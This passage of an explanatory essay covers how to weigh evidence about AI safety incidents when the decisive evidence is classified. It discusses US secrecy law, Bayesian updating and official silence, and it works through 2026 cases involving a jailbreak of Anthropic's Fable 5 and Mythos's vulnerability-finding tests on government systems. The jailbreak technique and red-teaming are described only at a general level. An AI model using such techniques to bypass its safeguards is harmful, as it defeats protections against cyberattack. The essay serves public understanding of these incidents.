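# Reasoning about AI safety incidents when the decisive evidence is classified

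## Background: classified evidence and how beliefs should change

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or shows a dangerous capability, dangerous behaviour or a safeguard failure. Outsiders can investigate many such incidents, for example by rerunning a published prompt or comparing the developer's account with users' reports. Sometimes the decisive evidence is classified, meaning that a government legally restricts it to authorised people because its release could harm national security. The public then has only indirect evidence, such as an unexplained government order, an anonymous quotation in a newspaper or a spokesperson's refusal to comment. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, in a letter that lacked specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's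 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Judging an incident when the decisive evidence is classified requires some knowledge of who may say what about that evidence and a rule for how much a piece of indirect evidence should change a belief.

### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question or a file of code, into outputs. Most current models learn to do this from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute on large AI developers, defines a frontier model more precisely as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

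Safeguards are measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. A developer may filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, or train the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards very broadly, from narrower ones that extract some information in specific circumstances. In a red-team test, people act as attackers to find such weaknesses before real attackers do. The more skill and time the testers put in, the more reassuring it is if they find nothing.

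Anthropic also suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, a claim that someone has jailbroken a given model is probably true before we see any evidence, and we learn little by confirming it. It matters much more how much the jailbreak unlocks and whether the same help was already available elsewhere. The second question is about what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

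### Classification and clearances

US presidents have set the country's classification rules by executive order since 1940 (Congressional Research Service, *The Protection of Classified Information*, 2023). The rules have often changed when a new administration took office. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) has lasted longer than most such orders, and neither of the next two administrations had replaced it by February 2023.

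Under that order, an official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have classification authority. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

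The condition about government control matters for AI because private companies build the frontier models. A company's logs and test results do not become classified just because they are alarming, but an agency's assessment of the same model may well be classified. So a company can be free to discuss a jailbreak without having access to the government's conclusions about it.

The order has three levels of classification, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. This harm is separate from the harm the incident did. A trivial jailbreak could be Top Secret if the government learned of it by intercepting a foreign agency's messages, while a severe accident with many witnesses might not be classified at all.

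The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. Outsiders have limited ways to check whether officials comply. People who already have lawful access can challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. Anyone else can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. Courts can review whether an agency has applied that exemption correctly, though the Congressional Research Service notes that judges have been wary of second-guessing the executive on national security. The prohibition is therefore only weak evidence against a cover-up in any particular case.

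Officials who classify information must normally set a date for declassifying it. The default is ten years ahead, but they can set a date up to 25 years ahead if the information is sensitive enough. There are exceptions, such as the identities of human sources. On the ordinary schedule, a file created in 2026 would open in 2036 or as late as 2051.

A clearance is official permission to see classified information. Under the Obama administration's order, a person who wants access must be found eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that they require the specific information for an authorised government task. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who comments on an AI incident may therefore have seen none of the evidence, because it lay outside their work.

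### Who may speak, and at what risk

The power to declassify information belongs mainly to the official who classified it, that person's successor in the post, and their supervisors. Unauthorised disclosure does not declassify information. After a leak (disclosure of non-public information to the press by an unnamed person), an official still may not confirm an accurate account or cite the classified file to correct an inaccurate one.

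Congress can also disclose classified material, though it seldom does. The intelligence committee of either chamber can vote for disclosure, and the president then has five days to object. An objection can send the question to the full chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House appeared to have used this procedure only once by early 2023, and the president declassified the document before any vote by the full House. More often the committees negotiate or wait. In 2002, when Congress finished its joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks, the executive branch withheld 28 pages, which were published with redactions in 2016.

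People who disclose classified information without permission can be reprimanded, suspended without pay, dismissed or stripped of their clearance. The same sanctions apply to government contractors and grantees, including AI company employees who hold a clearance under a government contract. Disclosure can also lead to criminal penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) explains that no single US statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. Prosecutors use several overlapping laws, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917. Under that act, disclosing national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison, even if the information isn't marked as classified.

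Prosecutors have used these laws mostly against spies, and less often against people who talk to the press. As of March 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets. Reporters may still go to jail for refusing to name a source to a grand jury, according to a Congressional Research Service summary of leak law. According to the same summary, employees may face discipline for leaking any kind of information, classified or not, although whistleblower protections give some of them relief.

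On paper, the order also punishes officials who classify information they shouldn't, with the same workplace sanctions, but the prison terms apply to disclosure. An official in doubt therefore has good reason to keep quiet whatever the truth is, which skews what the public hears. Some of those who do talk have their superiors' approval, some never had access to the evidence, and a few have decided that the risk is worth taking.

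### Commercial secrets and confidential reports

Companies also keep secrets, but under different rules. Commercial confidentiality typically covers training methods, model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and the design of safeguards. It protects the company against competitors and hackers, and the company can usually choose to waive it. Under California's statute, developers may redact the safety documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, whereas a classified assessment may leave no public trace.

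A single model can be subject to both state and commercial secrecy. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. It also called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The agencies' findings would then be state secrets and the model's workings would be commercial secrets, so neither the government nor the developer could publish a full account alone.

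State incident-reporting laws keep other material from the public. California exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2027, so the public may not even learn that a particular company had an incident.

### What happened, how serious it was, and why officials acted

People who argue about a secret incident are often trying to answer different questions. Some are asking what happened, such as whether a jailbreak worked or whether a model left its test environment, while others are asking how serious it was or why the authorities acted as they did. Strong evidence on one of these questions may be of little use in answering the others.

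A recording of a working jailbreak proves that the jailbreak exists, but to learn whether it matters, someone has to check whether other models or ordinary software give the same help. Documents proving that officials were sincerely alarmed would explain their order, but would not show whether they had understood the technical finding. Similarly, proof that officials wanted to punish a company would not rule out a flaw in its model. The same order could follow from a serious discovery, a cautious reading of a thin report, a quarrel with the company, or some mixture of these.

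In its June statement, Anthropic answered the first two questions by describing the technique it had seen and calling the results minor, but it could offer only its "understanding" of the government's reasons. Anthropic also had a stake in how serious the results seemed. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

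### Updating a belief in odds form

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It starts from a prior, the probability given to a claim before considering the new evidence. It then needs the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

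posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that a jailbreak offered attackers dangerous new help. A report then appears that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The claim is still more likely false than true, even though the report supports it.

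Suppose 20 of 100 incidents like this one are dangerous, and such a report appears in 60% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones. Dangerous incidents would then produce 12 reports and harmless ones 16, so about 43% of the 28 reports would come from dangerous incidents.

In the same figures, 8 of the 72 incidents without a report are dangerous, so if no report appears, the probability should fall to about 11%. Anyone who would treat a report as evidence for the claim has to treat its absence as evidence against it, however slight, and cannot count both outcomes as support.

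When evidence is equally likely whether or not a claim is true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the belief, however dramatic it feels. If a secrecy law makes officials behave the same way whether or not the claim is true, their behaviour has a ratio of 1. Estimating the ratio in a real case therefore means asking what the people involved, given their duties and incentives, would have done if the claim were true and if it were false.

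The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if each piece adds information the others don't contain. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second report only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%, where the first report left it.

Priors are a weak point for AI. Bengio and colleagues note that for most risks there is little systematic data on how common or how severe AI harms are, so two sensible people may begin far apart. The honest course is to try several starting points and see whether the conclusion survives:

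| Prior | Ratio of 1/3 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The sceptic in the top row and the worrier in the bottom row still disagree after evidence with a ratio of 3. Even a ratio of 10 leaves the sceptic's probability below 50%.

Learning that an incident happened can raise the chance that it was serious only slightly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rumoured jailbreak exists, and that one in ten real jailbreaks is serious. The chance of a serious jailbreak is then 6%. If the government confirms that the jailbreak exists and adds nothing else, the chance that it exists rises to 100%, but the chance that it is serious rises only to 10%.

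## Three AI cases from 2026

AI companies disclosed some test incidents in July and August 2026, but in three other cases that year the public got conflicting accounts and little of the evidence. In June the US government restricted two Anthropic models without spelling out why. A senator and an unnamed official gave different descriptions of a test of Anthropic's Mythos model on classified government systems. In November computer systems failed across the country, including an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

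A claim about these cases counts as documented if a named person or organisation has made it in public, or a document supports it, and no one involved has contradicted it. It counts as disputed if the parties contradict each other about it. Many of the other claims come only from unnamed sources. A documented claim can still be false, since a named speaker may be mistaken or have a stake in the answer.

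### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos is a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic released it in April to 12 selected US technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix flaws in their own code before hackers found them. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

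Accounts of the government's attitude before the release rest mostly on unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the planned date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic says on the record that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

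The Washington Post, whose report Herrera and Nolan relay, described a much less relaxed government, with the NSA already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and said that it did so quickly. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which publicly said there was no basis for linking it with China.

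Both accounts could be accurate, because one agency can lobby for controls while others say nothing to the company. But if the Post is right, some officials wanted to restrict Mythos before anyone had reported a jailbreak of Fable.

#### Amazon's report

The jailbreak came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to several news reports that rely on unnamed sources. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 and found prompts that drew out information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government, but accounts of its disclosure to the government differ.

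Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled for another reason. The officials encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The sources also said Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

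Axios' sources described a more deliberate approach, saying that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. They said at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a third version from Politico, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

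If officials asked for the test, they were probably already worried about Fable, which would fit the Post's account of the NSA. If Jassy instead raised the matter in passing, the jailbreak itself looks more like the cause of what followed. Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, which is compatible with Politico's version but does not confirm it.

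#### The deadline, the letter and the shutdown

An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" that they did not specify. A source familiar with Anthropic also told Fortune about the 90-minute deadline and said the government had given no earlier indication of such a threat. The two sources may be the same person, and the only accounts of the deadline come from Anthropic's side.

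Accounts differ on how much warning the company had. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Senior White House officials told Politico much the same and called the export controls a last resort. The two sides can be partly reconciled if officials spent the morning asking for a fix to the jailbreak and used the words "national security threat" only in the afternoon. If there was no such conversation before 1 p.m., one side's account is wrong, and the phone records would show which.

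The letter itself is better documented, although the government did not publish it. It came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Anthropic says it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of it, Anthropic needed government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic described the letter as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The approval requirement shut those users out until approval came, although it was not quite the same as a ban.

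By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for every customer worldwide, including Americans. Neither Anthropic's description of the letter nor the copy that Bloomberg obtained included any restriction on Americans in the United States. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export even inside the country, so the restriction applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Herrera and Nolan also report that the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic therefore complied with a narrower order by shutting the models down worldwide, which it presented as the only way to comply.

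#### Accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic said the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration it reviewed had found a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had read a written report it believed to be the basis for the order. It called the affair a misunderstanding.

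David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and was formerly its AI and crypto czar, gave a different account on X that weekend. He wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export controls when he refused. Sacks said the issue was serious but should be easy to resolve.

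His post appears to be the fullest explanation of the order that anyone on the government's side has given under their own name. It has no technical detail. The White House did not respond to several requests for comment from Herrera and Nolan.

Despite their different tones, both named accounts say that an outside party found a jailbreak and that Anthropic left the model up until the order came. They conflict on how much the jailbreak mattered. It is also unclear exactly what Amodei refused. Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to fix the flaw. Politico reported that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

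Unnamed officials explained part of the government's reasoning, maintaining that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. By this account, the officials were reacting to Anthropic's attitude as well as the flaw.

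Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the sort of questions that people defending a system would normally ask, which is what the model is for. Her view is strong evidence about what the report contained, but weaker evidence about whether the order was justified, because Anthropic chose her as a reader and she could not assess anything that officials knew from elsewhere.

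The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic and Moussouris were judging what the jailbreak produced, which was a few simple flaws that weaker models could also find. The officials were judging the model behind the safeguards. A jailbreak that produces only minor results has still bypassed the safeguards, and it matters what else the model can do. Those results were a fair measure of the danger if Amazon's technique worked only for requests to repair code, but they understated it if similar prompts could draw out much more of what Mythos can do. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which favours the first possibility but does not show how far this particular technique could go.

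#### Claims about China and the Pentagon

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. If true, this would make the order much easier to understand. Semafor also said it was unclear how the government had come to suspect this, or on what evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had said nothing to the company about Chinese use of Mythos, and that the company bars people in China from using its products. Neither statement rules the claim out, because officials may have kept the suspicion to themselves and users can evade a ban. This claim is separate from the one about the Korean telecommunications firm, which concerned a customer that Anthropic had chosen and, according to the Post, came before the jailbreak.

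The June order may also have had a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is contesting in court. The quarrel is documented, but its influence on the June order is disputed. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

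#### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. The talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 18 June lawmakers sent a letter about the order, and Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and on a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. The government partly cleared the models around 26 June and lifted the order entirely on 30 June. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

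The quick reversal could reflect an admission that the jailbreak had been minor, a fix by Anthropic for a real problem, or a bargain over future releases. According to press accounts from mid-June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If they did, they presumably settled for less, since many AI security experts say that no current model could meet that demand.

Several things remained unknown:

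- what evidence the government had beyond Amazon's report, if any
- how far the technique could be extended beyond the examples in that report
- what the reported NSA review examined and what it found
- whether anyone linked to China used the jailbreak, and why officials suspected it
- whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model
- what officials asked of Anthropic before 1 p.m. on 12 June, and how the company answered
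- which change, technical or political, led the government to lift the order

### The test of Mythos on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, which oversees the NSA. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. Warner's statement is documented, but his account of what the NSA's head told him is second-hand, and the public cannot tell which words came from the NSA's head and which from Warner. The claim changed further as others retold it.

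An unnamed official gave a narrower version on 23 June in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In this account, the model identified flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them.

The difference matters because breaking into a computer system takes several steps. An attacker has to find a flaw, work out how to exploit it, and then use it to get in. Even then, the attacker may land in a part of the system that holds nothing of value and need more flaws to reach the secret files. Many flaws are found but never exploited, for instance because another defence stands in the way. Warner's verb describes a completed break-in, but the unnamed official confirmed only that Mythos had found flaws.

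The break-ins are disputed, though the official did not flatly deny them. "Not necessarily" is consistent with Mythos having exploited some of the flaws, or with the official not knowing whether it had. Warner and the official agree that the model found weaknesses in classified systems, but they were probably both describing the same NSA findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent observers.

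The shared part of the story is easy to believe given what Mythos had done elsewhere. Herrera and Nolan report that it can find unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code that human experts had examined for decades, and can then combine them into a complete attack without help. A model with those abilities could plausibly have broken into some of the systems if the testers had let it, but they may well not have. An exploit can crash the system it targets, so testers working on live government networks have a good reason to stop once they have found the flaw. If they did stop there, the lack of break-ins would be weak evidence of what Mythos could do.

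How alarming the result was also depends on what the testers gave the model at the start. Finding flaws within hours is much less surprising if Mythos had the source code and a valid login than if it could see only what an outsider sees. Agencies normally keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so a real attacker would first need a way in. "Almost all" could also refer to either the few systems tested or every classified system the government runs.

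Knowing when the test took place would be useful even without the findings, because the test may also help explain the June order. If it took place before 12 June, some officials already knew what Mythos could find in their own networks when they heard that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. A jailbreak with trivial results could then have looked far more threatening to them than it did to Moussouris. If the test came later, it can't have contributed to the order, but it may have influenced how long the controls lasted.

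The public still does not know:

- when the test took place and which version of Mythos the testers used
- how many systems they tested, and how many of those had serious flaws
- whether the model exploited any flaw, and whether the testers had allowed it to
- what access, source code or human help it had
- whether older models or ordinary security tools would have found the same flaws
- what the head of the NSA said to Warner, word for word

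### The November outages

On Friday 13 November an outage led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop flights across the United States for about four hours. Within roughly a week, Microsoft's email and office products failed around the world, and Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase also had outages. On 17 November CNN reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the network the NSA uses for its internal communications was down (Bertrand 2026, *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say*).

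The leak was accurate on that point. The NSA acknowledged a problem the same day and attributed it to "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). The agency said the service had deteriorated temporarily during scheduled work and that its mission-critical capabilities remained operational, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

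That description understated three days of disruption to NSANet, the network staff use to exchange classified information. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that by Friday 20 November the agency was working under "normal conditions, with exceptions", and some facilities were still opening late for non-essential staff. Two unnamed sources told him that the disruption had not harmed intelligence work on the Middle East at the NSA's site in Georgia, or the agency's support for President Trump's trip to Asia.

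#### What officials said in public

Three senior officials testified to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there had been no "orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor". Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, went further and said there was no indication of malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents, although the bureau would keep looking. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries were not responsible. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, notes that Mullin had earlier said on television that AI may have been responsible for the halt to flights, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had also given varying explanations for the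 halt.

It is documented that the officials said they had found no attack, and nobody with access to the investigations contradicted them in public. Warner, from the opposing party, agreed the day before the hearing, though he called his assessment preliminary and said the incidents needed further investigation.

Clayton also gave a specific cause for the NSA outage in a television interview that week. He said staff had been patching PHP, a programming language widely used to run websites, and some systems did not come back up as expected afterwards. A patch changes software to fix a flaw, but it can break programs that relied on the old behaviour, so organisations normally test patches before installing them. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to Clayton and several other sources.

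Some evidence for this predates the outage. In October the NSA published an advisory recommending critical patches for PHP, which officials can't have made up in November to cover for an attack. The advisory shows that PHP needed urgent repairs at about the right time, but not that the repairs brought down NSANet. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the phrase "routine maintenance", unless staff installed urgent patches during maintenance that was already scheduled.

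#### Whether AI had found the flaws

The link to AI is a further claim. AI models have made it much quicker to find flaws in software, and attackers can use a flaw once it is known, so organisations have to install many patches in a hurry. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that staff under this pressure do not always have time to test every update fully. Forlini also cites a CNBC report from October that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. So weeks before its outage, at least one of the banks was rushing to patch flaws that an AI model had found.

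The administration's witnesses stopped short of saying this. Clayton told the committee that systems now needed patching more often because of "advancements in compute, and in applications". Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, points out that the witnesses did not say AI had found the flaws. Warner, by contrast, said in a statement on 17 November that AI was exposing vulnerabilities across huge numbers of systems at once and putting great strain on the organisations that had to fix them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, was more guarded, saying it was possible that faster patching could cause more outages.

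Several outlets reported that Congress had heard the AI explanation in private, and their reports all trace back to a single article in the Washington Sun. The Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress that patches prompted by AI had caused the outages. Starks, Forlini and Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, all credit the Sun, so their three stories don't further confirm what was said in the briefings. Tangermann quotes one of the Sun's sources, an unnamed congressional official, as saying, "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once". The explanation passed from the banks and the NSA to people in Congress, and then to the newspaper, before it reached the public.

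Forlini also had another source, a spokesperson for Warner's team, who told her that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. This is more specific than Warner's own statement, which named no affected system and gave no technical findings. But Warner's office may have learned it from the same briefings the Sun described, in which case the two reports share an origin even though neither copied the other.

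| Claim | Administration witnesses, 18 November | Warner and his office | Private briefings, according to the Washington Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching contributed to the outages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI had found the flaws | Did not specify | Yes | Yes |
| AI had found the PHP flaws at the NSA | Did not specify | Did not specify | Unclear |

The last row is the weakest part of the claim that AI indirectly brought down the NSA's network. Clayton's explanation requires only that someone found flaws in PHP, and people were doing that long before AI could. The general rise in AI discoveries makes it more likely that a model found these flaws, but doesn't prove it.

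Officials and lawmakers also disagreed about whether the outages were connected. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Clayton called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" in his testimony. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, answered that they were not coincidences, because cyberattacks were "exploding" and everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both could be right, since the outages may have had separate technical causes while the same pressure to patch quickly made each of them more likely.

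After the hearing and the NSA's return to near-normal work, it was still unknown:

- who or what found the PHP flaws that the NSA was patching
- which changes failed at Microsoft, the FAA and each of the banks, and whether any of them were the same
- what evidence led investigators to conclude that there had been no attack, and how much of it they had checked by 18 November
- what the NSA and the bank executives told Congress, and whether they presented AI's role as a finding or a guess
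- why the NSA's network took three days to recover from maintenance

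## What official silence shows

Officials left much of the June order, the Mythos test and the November outages unexplained. Official silence is an informed authority's refusal or failure to confirm, deny or explain something. It supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A secretive agency may be almost as likely to stay silent when the claim is false, so its silence isn't necessarily an admission.

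Suppose a fifth of all incidents are serious, and an agency stays silent about 95% of serious incidents and 80% of trivial ones. Out of 100 incidents, it will say nothing about 19 of the 20 serious ones and 64 of the 80 trivial ones. Only 19 of the 83 silences, or about 23%, concern serious incidents, so silence raises the probability that an incident is serious by about three percentage points.

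How often the agency stays silent about trivial incidents limits how much anyone can learn from its silence. This agency stays silent about 80% of them, so even if it never discussed a serious incident, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25. For silence to triple the odds that an incident was serious, the agency would have to comment on at least two thirds of trivial incidents. The table keeps the 20% prior and the 95% silence rate for serious incidents, and varies the silence rate for trivial ones.

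| Silence about trivial incidents | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a serious incident if the agency is silent | Chance if it comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% | 2% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 70% | 1% |

The last column takes into account only that the agency commented, not what it said. An agency that usually comments when an incident is trivial can reassure people by commenting, but its silence then suggests that an incident is serious. An agency that almost never comments reveals little by staying silent, but it also can't reassure people.

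### Replies that neither confirm nor deny

Some agencies try to keep the ratio at one by giving a Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that they have the requested records. The name comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, officially a private company's research ship, which the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. After the story broke in March 1975, the administration took CIA director William Colby's advice to stay silent, according to the blog Unredacted (2012). The next day's Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA".

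Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, then asked the CIA for records of its attempts to talk news organisations out of publishing the story. The agency replied that whether such records existed was itself classified. She sued, and in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. compared her position to that of someone refused a look at a document reading either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". If the CIA would give the same reply whether or not it had records, the reply is not evidence either way.

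In *Phillippi v. CIA*, the appeals court reversed a ruling for the CIA that a lower court had based on two sealed affidavits. It wanted the agency to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it refused to say whether records existed, and to let Phillippi test the explanation before a judge considered any secret arguments. Phillippi accepted that the government could sometimes refuse to say this. Unredacted and the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* nevertheless both present the case as a win for the agency.

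A Glomar response stops working if the agency uses it inconsistently. If staff answer "no records" whenever a search finds nothing, a refusal to confirm or deny amounts to a yes. The agency therefore has to refuse in mundane cases too. RCFP's *D.C. appeals court upholds CIA Glomar response* describes a man who asked why the United States had barred his grandfather from the country. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records on the grandfather, and the court allowed it. Refusals like this make the CIA's other refusals harder to interpret, even if they look excessive for a question about family history.

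Another part of the government can also undermine the policy. While the CIA was refusing to discuss the Glomar Explorer, the government disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case that it was involved with the ship. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, maintained that only the government's ownership of the ship could be public, yet documents from the tax case also mentioned a "recovery program" under commercial cover. In May 1977, the Carter administration abandoned the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role, according to the D.C. Circuit's later opinion in *Phillippi v. CIA*.

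Courts do not treat press reports as official acknowledgement, however convincing the reports are. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts two rulings. The CIA lost its Glomar defence over drone strike records because the agency itself had acknowledged having some. The NSA kept its defence in a suit by EPIC, a privacy group, despite widespread news reports that the agency had a partnership with Google. The NSA's winning in court was no reason to doubt those reports.

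Silence also tends to leave the details unresolved. Bennett (2024), writing in the journal of the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, recalls that some outlets reported that the ship had recovered nuclear-tipped torpedoes and a code journal from the Soviet submarine, while the Washington Post reported that it had raised the whole submarine. Officials had reason to keep quiet either way, so no one could tell from their silence which report was right.

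### When silence should mean bad news

Economists have shown that silence should be damning under some conditions. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box that could hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can state it at no cost, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later.

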